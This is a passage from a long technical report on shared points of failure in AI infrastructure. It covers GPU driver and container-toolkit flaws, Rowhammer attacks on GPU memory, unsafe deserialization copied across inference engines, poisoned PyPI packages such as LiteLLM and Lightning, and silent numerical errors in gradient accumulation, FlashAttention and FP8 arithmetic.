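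Drivers are also awkward to update. The operator has to stop every job that uses a server's GPUs before replacing the driver, and check that the new version works with its customers' software. A cloud provider may need to agree on a time with many customers, all of whom would prefer to keep working. Operators also have a financial reason to wait, since idle GPUs earn nothing.

### Flaws in the Container Toolkit

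Researchers had already found ways to escape containers through another piece of Nvidia software, the Nvidia Container Toolkit. The toolkit gives a container access to the host's GPUs by placing the driver's libraries inside it. It does this with high privileges, before the container's own program starts.

In September 2024 Nvidia fixed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in its container toolkit discovered by the cloud security company Wiz. The toolkit checked a file shortly before using it, and a malicious container could change what was there in between. This could give the container access to the host's entire file system, and from there control of the host. Wiz estimated that roughly a third of cloud environments were at risk.

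In July 2025 Wiz disclosed a second flaw, CVE-2025-23266, with a similar result. One of the toolkit's privileged setup steps accepted settings from the container it was preparing, so the container could influence code that ran outside it. Wiz estimated that 37 percent of cloud environments were at risk. Nvidia rated both flaws 9.0 on the standard ten-point severity scale.

Wiz's estimates measure how widely companies had installed the vulnerable software, not how many of them an attacker could have broken into. The attacker first has to get a malicious container onto the machine. That is easy in a cloud service that lets any customer bring a container, and harder at a company that runs only containers it has built itself. Such a company could still be attacked this way if it made an exception and downloaded one from an untrustworthy source.

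Exposure to the two flaws depended on how operators gave containers access to GPUs. Those who used a standard named the Container Device Interface were safe from the 2024 flaw, but in toolkit versions before 1.17.5 they were the only ones exposed to the 2025 flaw. An operator who switched to the interface because of the first flaw and then put off updating would have been exposed to the second as a result.

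Nvidia's first fix for CVE-2024-0132 was incomplete, so even operators who installed it immediately remained vulnerable for about four months, until the company issued another in February 2025. A faulty fix is itself a common cause of failure, because all the operators who update promptly install it.

Neither flaw affected Google's TPUs, which do not use the toolkit. But Google also rents out Nvidia GPUs, so cloud customers who rented them could have been exposed even though Google's own models were not. Companies using the same data center can have quite different exposure to a flaw, depending on which machines they rent.

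### The bulletins of September 2026

On 30 September 2026, Nvidia published security bulletins covering 114 flaws, one of which it rated 9.9 out of 10. The count depends partly on how hard people searched, so a large number does not necessarily mean that the software had become worse. Each fix also leaves fewer flaws for attackers to find.

Nobody has established a link between the breach in Gwangju and any of these 114 flaws or the two flaws in the Container Toolkit. KBY Technologies notes that NHN Cloud blamed a GPU driver, which is separate from the toolkit.

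Knowing which flaw the attacker used would show which defence failed. The first known attempt to break in came 60 days after the bulletins. If the attacker used a flaw that Nvidia had just fixed, NHN Cloud could have prevented the breach by updating within two months, and other operators who had updated were safe. If Nvidia did not know about the flaw, even operators who updated immediately were vulnerable, and the only protection was to limit what an attacker could reach. NHN Cloud says it has since applied security patches but does not say which ones, so both explanations remain possible.

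The two cases would also have very different values of β, the share of failures that come from a common cause in the beta-factor model. Operators install a published fix at different times, so only some are vulnerable at any given moment, and β falls as the fix spreads. A flaw that nobody has reported to Nvidia leaves all of them vulnerable at once. An attacker who found one and had enough resources could break into many sites in the same week, although such wide use would make detection more likely.

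### Rowhammer and the memory beside the chip

A driver update can fix faulty code, but it cannot change how a memory chip behaves physically. DRAM, the usual kind of computer memory, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read a cell, the chip must activate its whole row. If a program activates the same row many thousands of times in quick succession, the electrical disturbance can drain charge from cells in neighbouring rows, turning a stored 1 into a 0 or the reverse. This effect, known as Rowhammer, lets a program alter memory that it has no permission to access.

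Yoongu Kim and colleagues described the effect in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014). They tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and produced errors in 110. The errors occur because manufacturers pack memory cells ever more closely together, so every manufacturer's memory is affected to some extent. Manufacturers have since added defences, such as refreshing the neighbours of a row that a program activates unusually often, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

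For about a decade this research dealt mostly with the memory of ordinary processors. Then Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto showed in *GPUHammer* (2025) that the same thing can happen on an Nvidia GPU. They used an RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud providers also rent out. Its GDDR6 memory sits in separate chips around the processor. The researchers produced eight bit flips and used them to attack neural networks that classify photographs. By changing a single bit, they reduced a model's accuracy from about 80 percent to 0.1 percent, which is what random guessing would achieve with the 1,000 categories in the standard test for such models.

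The way computers store numbers explains how one bit can do so much damage. In FP16, a common 16-bit format, a typical weight has the value

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024)

where s is one bit for the sign, e is a number of five bits known as the exponent, and m is a number of ten bits. Nearly all the weights in a neural network are small, so the highest bit of the exponent is normally 0. If that bit flips to 1, e increases by 16 and the weight becomes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as large. A weight of 0.01 turns into about 655. This one huge value then swamps the others as it passes through the network. The effect is more extreme in bf16, another 16-bit format, which has eight bits for the exponent. There the same flip multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, and 0.01 becomes about 3 × 10³⁶. A flip in the lowest bit of m, on the other hand, would change the weight by less than a tenth of a percent, and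 probably nobody would notice.

GPUHammer works only if the attacker's program and the victim's take turns on the same GPU, which many providers do not allow. An operator would also quickly notice if a model's answers became no better than random guesses, and could reload the weights from a clean copy. To alter a model's behaviour subtly, an attacker would need much finer control over which bits flip.

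In 2026 researchers showed that flipping bits in GPU memory could do far more damage than spoiling a model. The GDDRHammer and GeForge attacks flipped bits in the GPU's page tables, the records that keep one program out of another's memory. This let the attacker reach the host computer's main memory and take control of the computer. Operators can block this route by turning on the IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device may use. A third attack, GPUBreach, got past the IOMMU by combining bit flips with bugs in Nvidia's driver. Nvidia can close that route by fixing the bugs, but the memory remains vulnerable to bit flips.

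### Error correction and its limits

Nvidia responded to GPUHammer by advising customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores check bits along with the data. A common form of ECC chooses these bits so that any two valid patterns differ in at least four places. If one bit flips, the damaged pattern is still closest to the correct one, and the GPU can restore it. If two bits flip, the pattern lies halfway between valid ones, so the GPU detects an error but cannot repair it. Three flips can bring the pattern closest to the wrong valid pattern, and the GPU may then change the data to a false value without warning.

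This was good advice for the attack Nvidia faced, because the Toronto researchers had produced only single bit flips. But on the A6000, ECC takes up 6.25 percent of the memory and slows some AI programs by as much as 10 percent. The card comes with ECC turned off, and an operator who had never heard of GPUHammer would have had little reason to turn it on. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell data-center chips have ECC on by default. Two companies with the same hardware weakness could therefore face quite different risks, depending on this one setting.

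ECC was never a complete defence against Rowhammer. In 2019 a group at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam showed with ECCploit, an attack on ordinary server memory, that an attacker can defeat ECC by flipping enough bits in one place. In August 2026 GPUThor defeated ECC on Nvidia GPUs too. ECC is still worth leaving on because it repairs accidental errors and stops weaker attacks, but on cards vulnerable to GPUThor, operators can no longer rely on it to make sharing a GPU with strangers safe. Giving each customer a whole GPU is safer but costs more, because a customer with little work leaves much of it idle.

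The largest AI models mostly run on chips with stacked memory (HBM) rather than GDDR6. The Toronto researchers also tried GPUHammer on Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip with HBM, and on the RTX 3080, a gaming card, and produced no bit flips on either. Those results are reassuring about GPUHammer, but they do not show that HBM is immune, since the attack may only have been badly suited to the chip.

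*An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips* (2023), by Ataberk Olgun and colleagues at ETH Zurich, provides direct evidence that RowHammer can flip bits in HBM. The researchers used a programmable test board that let them control the memory directly and turn off protections such as ECC. An attacker who rents a GPU has no such control, so a practical attack on a data center would be much harder. Newer generations of HBM also correct some errors inside the memory chips.

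If somebody developed a practical attack on HBM, buying accelerators from different designers might not give much protection. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips also use HBM, and the same three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the HBM in American accelerators. An attack that works on one accelerator could still fail on another, because designers use different memory controllers and protections. Replacing a vulnerable HBM stack would mean replacing the whole accelerator, because manufacturers mount the memory in the same package as the processor.

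## Copied code and poisoned packages around PyTorch

An operator can easily check whether a server runs Nvidia's driver, but it is much harder to notice that two programs with different names and owners contain the same flaw. Programs around PyTorch have come to share flaws in two main ways. Programmers copied unsafe code from one project into another, and attackers slipped malicious code into packages that many other programs install automatically.

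### One unsafe pattern in six inference engines

A large model often runs as several processes on several servers, which pass data to one another over the network. Many inference engines use a messaging library called ZeroMQ for this. A network carries only bytes, so the sender converts its Python objects into bytes and the receiver converts them back, a step called deserialization.

Python's standard tool for turning objects into messages is pickle. A pickled message is like a small program for rebuilding the objects, and it can make Python call almost any function. This is harmless if both ends are trustworthy, but if a server unpickles messages from strangers, anyone who can reach it over the network can run code on it.

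In 2024 researchers at the security company Oligo Security found this weakness in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. Llama Stack used a ZeroMQ function that unpickles whatever arrives, and it did not check who had sent the message. The researchers then found nearly the same code in other inference engines. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* names the pattern and describes six affected projects:

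| Project | Maintainer | Known source of the unsafe code | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | Not traced | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
| vLLM | Open-source project | Not traced | Made a new, safe engine the default, May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM | Nvidia | Not traced | Added a check on who sent a message, May 2025 |
| SGLang | Open-source project | vLLM | Incomplete fixes |
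| Max Server | Modular | vLLM and SGLang | Replaced pickle with msgpack, June 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft (research software) | Not traced | None |

JSON and msgpack are formats that hold data and no instructions.

The evidence of copying is strongest for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Meta's flaw was the first one Oligo Security found, and The Hacker News' *Researchers find serious AI bugs* (2025) calls it the root cause of the whole group. However, Oligo gives no evidence that vLLM or Nvidia copied it. Their programmers may have made the mistake separately, since the ZeroMQ function is convenient and documentation rarely includes a warning about the danger. Competent people can easily make the same mistake independently, as with the geometry errors in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

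These six engines come from six organizations, but the flaw had at most four independent origins because vLLM, SGLang and Max Server share one. A company that ran vLLM and kept SGLang as a backup would have had the flaw in both. Counting products overstated the diversity because a product's name doesn't show who wrote each file.

Copied code is also harder to repair than a shared library. The owner of a shared library can fix a flaw once, and the programs that use it get the fix when they update. When teams have copied the code instead, each must discover that its copy has the flaw and write its own repair. Security scanners may not help, because many of them look up each package's name and version in a catalogue of known flaws. They can miss a flaw listed under vLLM when the affected file has been copied into another project.

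Even the completed repairs did not remove all the unsafe code. vLLM's new engine was safe, but DigiconAsia reported that the older one remained vulnerable, so operators still using it had to switch. The pattern also reappeared in SGLang. In March 2026 CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates reports of software flaws, described another case in the part of SGLang that generates images and other media, and it has since described one in a backup subsystem. Removing unsafe code from one file does not stop programmers from writing it again in another. Oligo Security observes that AI coding tools tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe, which may make the problem worse.

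It is unclear how many operators an attacker could have reached. SGLang's project page lists xAI, Nvidia, AMD and the main American cloud companies among its adopters, but the list does not show where each company uses the software or how it has set up its network. Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. ZeroMQ has many other uses, so the number of vulnerable engines was probably much smaller. Operators who kept the connections on a private network were exposed only to attackers who had already got into that network.

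### PyTorch's safe loading option

Pickle also led to a flaw in PyTorch itself. PyTorch's `torch.load` function loads a trained model's weights from a file so that a program can run the model or continue training it. Since the traditional PyTorch file format uses pickle, a malicious model file can run code on the computer that opens it.

Developers often download models from people they don't know, so PyTorch added an option, `weights_only=True`. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* explains that this option was meant to restrict loading to simple types such as lists, dictionaries and tensors (arrays of numbers). PyTorch's documentation presented the option as safe.

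The researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that a malicious file could still run code with the option turned on, in a report reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Its severity score was 9.3 out of 10. PyTorch released the repaired version, 2.6.0, in January 2025, and the public entry dates from April, so developers who updated promptly were protected before most people heard of the problem.

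The flaw in this one function affected so many users because almost any PyTorch program that works with saved models calls it, directly or through another library, whatever chip the program runs on. The flaw also exposed developers who had followed the security advice, because the option they had turned on was the part that failed. Nvidia's incomplete fix for its container toolkit similarly left operators who updated promptly exposed.

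The exposure was probably smaller for a large lab that mostly loads its own files, because an attacker would first have to replace one of them. Researchers who test other people's models run a greater risk. Docker Scout lists an estimated chance of about 0.2 percent that the flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days, so it looks severe but not especially likely to attract attacks. Instead of relying on PyTorch's option, developers could also use Hugging Face's safetensors format, which stores only the numbers and a description of their layout, with no instructions to run.

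### How a poisoned package spreads

Most Python programmers install other people's code with a tool such as pip, which downloads packages from a public registry, PyPI. Pip also fetches the packages those packages need, often through several levels. It normally installs the newest compatible version of each unless somebody has pinned a particular one. An attacker who publishes under a trusted name can therefore reach every machine that installs the package before anybody notices, even if the package had no flaws beforehand.

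In an early case involving PyTorch, in December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package named torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch's nightly builds, the unfinished versions it releases every day for testing, depended on a genuine package of the same name, which PyTorch kept in its own registry. The pip installer gave priority to the PyPI package, so people who used pip to install a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the malicious one. Users downloaded it thousands of times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious PyTorch Package Downloaded Thousands of Times*.

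The malware uploaded details of the computer, the keys used to log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, according to PyTorch (2022). It ran only if a program imported the triton package, which PyTorch does not do by default. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected, so most users were never at risk. SC Magazine's *Popular machine learning framework PyTorch compromised with malicious dependency* reported that the person responsible apologized, said the malware was for security research, and claimed to have deleted the data. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

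### The LiteLLM compromise

An attack in 2026 reached far more machines in much less time. LiteLLM is a library that lets an application use AI services from many companies. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. Like the CrowdStrike outage, the compromise began with a security product. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces it to Trivy, a security scanner in the project's build process. Attackers had earlier compromised Trivy and apparently used it to steal the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

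The malware searched for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers. One of the two versions did so as soon as somebody installed it. That version also had a bug that made it start more and more copies of itself, and according to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, this bug made the attack visible. If the attackers had avoided the bug, they might have gone unnoticed for longer.

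Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available:

| Source | Time online | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is probably the most reliable source on timing, because PyPI's own staff removed the packages. The two download counts differ mostly because they cover periods of different lengths. The rates are similar, at about 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute. Neither figure is a count of victims, because automated systems may download the same package many times a day.

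PyPI used its figures to estimate how many users had left LiteLLM unpinned. Programmers and automated systems normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. If roughly 800 installs a minute fetched a malicious version, 40 to 50 percent of installs were taking the newest release.

Many people also got LiteLLM through other software. FutureSearch identified 2,337 packages that depend on it directly, and 88 percent of them allowed a malicious version. Someone installing one of those packages could have received the malware without having heard of LiteLLM.

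### A poisoned training library

PyTorch Lightning handles the routine parts of training a PyTorch model, such as repeating the training steps and saving the model at intervals. On 30 April 2026 the company behind it, Lightning AI, warned that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that appeared to steal credentials. It was still investigating the cause when it last updated the warning, on 12 May, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026). These versions were available for 42 minutes, according to a press report cited by Machine Herald (2026).

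The malicious code ran when a program imported the library. It took credentials from files, the memory of running programs and cloud services, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-3201* (2026). Training machines may hold credentials for a company's stored data and weights, so the theft could have been more damaging than the short period suggests.

Lightning AI has not disclosed how many people installed the bad versions. PyPI carries the library under two names, `lightning` and the older `pytorch-lightning`. The company's advisory appears under the older name, but Snyk's *Lightning PyPI compromise* found that only `lightning` was infected. That package had about 311,000 downloads a day, or some 9,000 in 42 minutes. If 40 to 50 percent of those were unpinned, as with LiteLLM, roughly 4,000 downloads contained the malware. The estimate is rough because users of a training library may pin versions more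 or less often than LiteLLM users.

The damage also spread beyond AI. Intercom, which makes customer service software, found that somebody there had installed pyannote-audio, a speech analysis library that depends on Lightning. VPN Central's *PyTorch Lightning and Intercom packages hit by credential-stealing supply chain attack* describes how this let attackers compromise Intercom's own JavaScript and PHP packages. Each stolen publishing credential can let attackers publish under another trusted name. The same attackers had also poisoned Xinference, a library for running AI models, a week before Lightning, according to Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Lightning PyPI compromise*.

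### Defences at large labs

A lab can protect itself with a lock file, which records the exact version of every package and a checksum that reveals any change. LiteLLM's official container image used pinned versions and was not affected by the attack. FutureSearch concluded that a lock file made before the attack would have protected its users if they did not regenerate it while the bad versions were online.

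PyPI also recommends a waiting period, during which the installer ignores new releases. A three-day wait would have kept out the LiteLLM and Lightning malware, but not torchtriton, which was online for longer. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises making exceptions for them. And it only helps if somebody finds the malware before the wait ends. PyPI received 13 reports from users about LiteLLM, and if everybody waited, fewer users would send such reports. The registry would then depend more on automated scanners, although one of these took only 18 minutes to flag the malicious Lightning releases.

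Size works against a large lab here. Suppose that 1,000 employees each install the newest version of some package once a month, at random times, and that a malicious version is online for 152 minutes, as LiteLLM's was by PyPI's account. A particular employee has a probability of 152/43,200, or about 0.35 percent, of installing it. The probability that at least one employee does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0035)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97

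If the lab neither pins package versions nor waits before installing new releases, it is almost certain to have at least one infected machine. The damage then depends on how much an attacker can reach from that machine.

In May 2026 attackers poisoned TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries for building web applications, apparently as part of the same campaign that hit Lightning. OpenAI disclosed in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that the malware had infected two employees' computers and stolen a limited number of credentials from its source code repositories. At the time, OpenAI was introducing a control that blocks packages below a minimum age, but these two computers did not have it yet.

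OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had reached its production systems, customer data or intellectual property. But the repositories contained the certificates that identify its applications as genuine, so it had to replace the certificates and ask Mac users to update those applications. Its internal barriers seem to have worked, although this is the company's own account, and other labs may have had worse incidents without disclosing them.

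Some companies also run an internal mirror, a private copy of the registry from which employees install approved packages. A mirror helps only if someone checks new versions before adding them, or at least delays adding them. The leading labs do not publish which versions their training clusters run or how they approve updates, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them would install the same bad release at the same time.

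### Private forks

A lab can also make its own copy of an open-source project, called a private fork, and develop it separately. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, built its internal inference engine on an early fork of vLLM that was more than a year old when the company described it. A flaw introduced into vLLM after the split, or a poisoned new release, would not reach DeepSeek automatically.

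But a fork keeps every flaw that was in the code when the fork was made, and it does not automatically receive later repairs. SGLang, for example, still had its copy of vLLM's unsafe code after vLLM had changed its own default. A private fork also gets less outside scrutiny. DeepSeek chose not to publish its full engine, so only its own engineers can check which of vLLM's old flaws remain. Its training framework still relies on PyTorch, so forking vLLM did not protect that framework from flaws like the one in `torch.load`.

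Forks take a lot of work to maintain, and the usual reason for having one, speed, may be weakening. The vLLM project, which has a stake in the result, reports that a service running its public code came first in an independent ranking of inference speed for one large model. On DeepSeek V3.2, the service was more than four times as fast as most of its competitors. All the improvements were already in the public version or on their way into it. If companies can get the best performance from public code, more of them will probably run the same engine, including on Huawei's Ascend chips, which vLLM also supports.

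### Exposure through a contractor

A lab's own defences do not cover its suppliers. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Mercor had confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, and published samples. Nolan could not confirm reports that the theft included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects.

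Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Anthropic's different mix of chips did not protect it, because all three labs used the same contractor.

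## Silent numerical errors in training

Unlike poisoned packages, silent errors are accidental. A program or chip computes slightly wrong numbers without warning. These errors are easy to miss because the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, often keeps falling.

### The wrong average in gradient accumulation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The loss for a batch is normally averaged over all the tokens the model has to predict. A large batch may not fit in a GPU's memory, so developers often split it into micro-batches, compute the gradient for each in turn, add up the gradients, and only then adjust the weights. This method, called gradient accumulation, should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once.

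Until October 2024 several training libraries got the average wrong. They computed the mean loss of each micro-batch and then took the mean of those means, which is generally correct only if every micro-batch has the same number of tokens. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 2.0, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 1.0. The correct loss is

(10 × 2.0 + 90 × 1.0) / 100 = 1.10

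but the faulty code gave

(2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.50

The harm comes mainly from the gradient, which weights tokens the same way as the inflated loss. Each token in the short micro-batch counts five times as much as it should and nine times as much as a token in the long one, so the model learns more from short texts than the developer intended.

The error became widely known when Daniel and Michael Han described it in *Bugs in LLM Training* on 15 October 2024. The Hans run Unsloth, which makes software for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They credit a researcher named Zhaofeng with finding the error in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it the week before their post.

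To find the cause, the Hans trained a model on batches of 16 texts, split in different ways, from a single micro-batch of 16 texts to 16 micro-batches of one. The more they split the batch, the higher the loss. When they removed the division by the number of tokens, all the loss curves matched, so the division had to be the main cause. Many people had suspected rounding errors from adding up so many gradients.

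Their proof that the faulty loss is always higher assumes that every text has the same total loss, whatever its length. If the 10 tokens had a mean loss of 1.0 and the 90 tokens a mean loss of 2.0, the faulty code would still give 1.50, but the correct answer would be 1.90. The loss was probably too high in their tests because a model has less context in a short text and so predicts it less well.

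The Hans measured the effect on trained weights by fine-tuning an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model, and comparing it with one trained on full batches. The distance between the two grew from 0.0196 to 0.0286 as the number of micro-batches increased. They estimated the part due to rounding at 0.0068. They did not report whether the adapters made the model's answers worse.

Their post says the error affected "everyone's training", which is probably an exaggeration. In the first, longest stage of training, developers usually pack texts together into sequences of equal length, so the micro-batches have equal numbers of tokens and the error disappears. Fine-tuning examples vary much more in length. People fine-tuning with little GPU memory were the most exposed, since they had to split their batches the most. Large labs could still have made the same mistake when averaging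 across many GPUs that each processed a share of the texts.

The faulty code gave equal weight to every micro-batch, so a text's influence depended on how many others happened to fit into memory beside it. A developer might want every text to count equally, but the old method did not do that, and a developer would have no reason to choose the weighting it produced.

Within two days the Hans had worked with Hugging Face on a fix for its widely used Transformers library. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes the corrected method, which counts the tokens to predict in all the micro-batches and divides the summed loss by that total. Transformers' *Fix `num_items_in_batch` over-counting for causal LM losses* later corrected a small error in the count. The library had included the first token of each text, which the model does not predict. For texts of 100 tokens, this would make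 the loss about 1 percent too low.

A shared library explains only part of how the error spread. People working independently also make it, because taking a mean of means is a natural way to write the calculation. In the PyTorch forum thread *Gradient accumulation gives different results compared to full batch*, a user traced a discrepancy in a separate training program to the same cause.

### Biased rounding in FlashAttention

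Nearly all large language models use attention, an operation that lets the model draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. For each token, the model scores every earlier token and turns the scores into positive weights. It then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of values, which are lists of numbers that represent the earlier tokens. A straightforward program stores the score for every pair of tokens, which takes a lot of memory for long texts. The FlashAttention kernel avoids this by computing the scores in small blocks in the chip's fastest memory.

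From 2023, people training small GPT-2 models with FlashAttention in bf16 reported that the loss would fall normally for several thousand steps and then shoot up. Ordinary attention or 32-bit numbers (FP32) prevented this, but both were slower, and nobody knew the cause. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) traced the failure to how the kernel rounds numbers.

The researchers recorded the order of the training data in a failed run, then repeated the run with the same order, changing one part at a time. Turning off the division into blocks made no difference. Using ordinary attention in only the second of the model's 12 layers prevented the failure, as did computing the attention output in FP32. They traced the problem to the kernel's multiplication of the attention weights by the values.

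The kernel scales the weights so that the largest is exactly 1. If two tokens tie for the highest score, both have a weight of 1, and the kernel adds their values at full size. In the cases that caused trouble, most of these values were negative. The kernel then rounds the sum to bf16, which keeps only seven bits after the leading 1.

In an example from the paper, the exact sum is about −4.70399, which lies between the adjacent bf16 numbers −4.6875 and −4.71875. It is just past their midpoint, −4.703125, so the chip rounds it to −4.71875, an error of about −0.0148.

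A sum like this often falls near the midpoint between two adjacent bf16 numbers. These numbers are 1/64 apart between 2 and 4 but 1/32 apart between 4 and 8, so adding two from the first range gives either a bf16 number or a midpoint. The standard rule rounds some midpoints up and others down, so it causes no bias on its own. But other tokens with small weights also contribute to the sum. If their contributions are negative too, they push it just past the midpoint, and the chip rounds it to the more negative number. When the two large values add up to a bf16 number, rounding removes only the small contributions, which leaves a tiny positive error. The large errors are nearly all negative, so they do not cancel.

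Random errors do far less damage over a long training run than errors biased in one direction. If each of n steps adds an independent error of typical size s that is equally likely to be positive or negative, the total error grows roughly as s√n, whereas an average bias of b per step adds up to nb. After 10,000 steps, random errors of size 1 add up to about 100, while a bias of only 0.1 adds up to 1,000.

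For the bias to accumulate in the weights, the errors must also push them in the same direction. When FlashAttention computes the gradient, it multiplies the attention output by the output's own gradient and adds up the products for each token. Qiu and Yao call this sum δ. In the affected parts of the model, the output error and the output's gradient were both usually negative, which made δ too large. They show that the resulting error in the gradient of one set of weights is approximately

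α × R × Σ (δ_low − δ_high)

Here α is a constant, R is a pattern of changes to the weights, and the sum is taken over all tokens of the difference between δ computed in bf16 and in FP32. R was similar across tokens and training steps. In the steps before the failure, the sum was consistently positive, so the error kept moving the weights in the same direction until the loss exploded.

The repair changes the scaling only when several scores tie for the highest, and it keeps every weight below 1. In exact arithmetic this does not change the result, because attention divides by the sum of the weights at the end. With the repair, a small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without failing, and a medium-sized one for 100,000. Subtracting a small fixed number from the scores would have been a simpler way to keep the weights below 1, but it would have introduced its own bias.

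Buying different chips would not have prevented this failure. Qiu and Yao found the same behaviour on Nvidia's A100 and RTX 4090 and on Huawei's Ascend 910B. The bias comes from combining this way of computing attention with a number format that many chips use, so a separately written kernel could have the same bias.

The number of developers affected is less clear. Qiu and Yao studied only GPT-2, and developers of larger models often use other techniques to keep attention stable, such as normalizing the numbers that go into the attention scores. Qiu and Yao think such techniques work partly by breaking up the repeated pattern R. The failure also makes the training loss explode, so a team would waste time and computing power but would be unlikely to release the model without noticing.

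### Hopper's limited precision in FP8

A matrix multiplication mostly involves multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products. FP8 numbers have only 8 bits, so chips can multiply them quickly, but adding thousands of products accurately takes many more bits. Developers commonly expected chips to add the products in FP32, which keeps 23 bits after the leading 1.

While training its V3 model, DeepSeek found that Nvidia's Hopper chips keep only about 14 bits of each product when adding products together. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the chip adds 32 products at a time. It shifts them to line up with the largest, as one lines up decimal points when adding on paper, and then cuts off the remaining bits. DeepSeek's later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), says the chip keeps 13 bits after the leading bit.

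If a chip keeps 13 bits after the leading one and discards any smaller bits, the smallest amount it can add to a running total of 1 is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012. If it adds 0.0001 to that total ten thousand times, it discards each addition, and the total stays at 1 instead of reaching 2. Real products vary in size and sign, and many of the errors cancel. When DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices with 4,096 products in each sum, the largest relative error was nearly 2 percent.

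DeepSeek's workaround was to stop after every 128 products, move the partial sum to another part of the chip that adds in full FP32, and start again from zero. The partial sums stay small, so the chip cuts off less of each product. The extra step adds little time because the chip can do other multiplications during it. In tests on two smaller models, the loss with DeepSeek's FP8 method stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss in bf16. The tests covered the whole method, which also kept the most sensitive operations in higher precision, so they do not show how much the workaround contributed.

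Anyone training in FP8 on Hopper chips could be exposed to the limited precision, which DeepSeek noted was still the default in some FP8 software. It is hard to say whether these users should have known about it. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) reports that Nvidia's manual describes Hopper's FP8 additions as having between half and single precision, which is vague but accurate. However, engineers working on vLLM said the same hardware was documented as adding in FP32. For its Ada chips, which have the same limit, Nvidia promised at least single precision in the manual.

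Later chips fixed the problem. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, measured the precision by adding tiny numbers to 1 and making them larger until they showed up in the result. They then built software models of the chips and compared them with the real hardware on as many as ten million random inputs. For FP8 they found:

| Chip | Generation | Bits kept after the leading one |
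|---|---|---|
| L40S | Ada | 13 |
| H100 and H200 | Hopper | 13 |
| B200 and RTX PRO 6000 | Blackwell | 25 |

They also found that a Hopper chip's precision depends on the instruction a program uses. One instruction converts FP8 numbers to a 16-bit format, and the chip then keeps 25 bits. Two kernels can therefore give different answers on the same H100, so knowing which chip a developer uses is not enough to tell whether the developer was exposed.

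A developer using another company's chips could have avoided the problem. Intel's Gaudi accelerators always add FP8 products in FP32, according to *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025). Gaudi and Nvidia's GPUs follow the same FP8 specification, which defines the number format but lets chip designers decide how to add the numbers.

The same weakness appeared again in the inference engine vLLM. When attention runs in FP8, the number of products in a sum grows with the length of the text and can exceed 100,000. In *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues asked a model to find a detail hidden in a text of about 128,000 tokens. On Hopper, it succeeded 91 percent of the time in bf16 but only 13 percent in FP8. After they moved the partial sums to real FP32 storage, much as DeepSeek had done, FP8 accuracy rose to 89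 percent. This step was unnecessary on Nvidia's newer B200.

The fix, jmkuebler's *Add two-level accumulation for SM90 FP8 FWD to mitigate long-context accuracy drops* (2025), entered the code in November 2025, more than ten months after DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek had published its own FP8 kernels by then, but its workaround protected only people who used them. Every team with its own kernel had to find and fix the problem separately, as with the unsafe code that inference engines copied from one another. The fix also makes reading long inputs slower, so vLLM lets users turn it off, and some who do may run into the error again.

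### Silent data corruption in single machines

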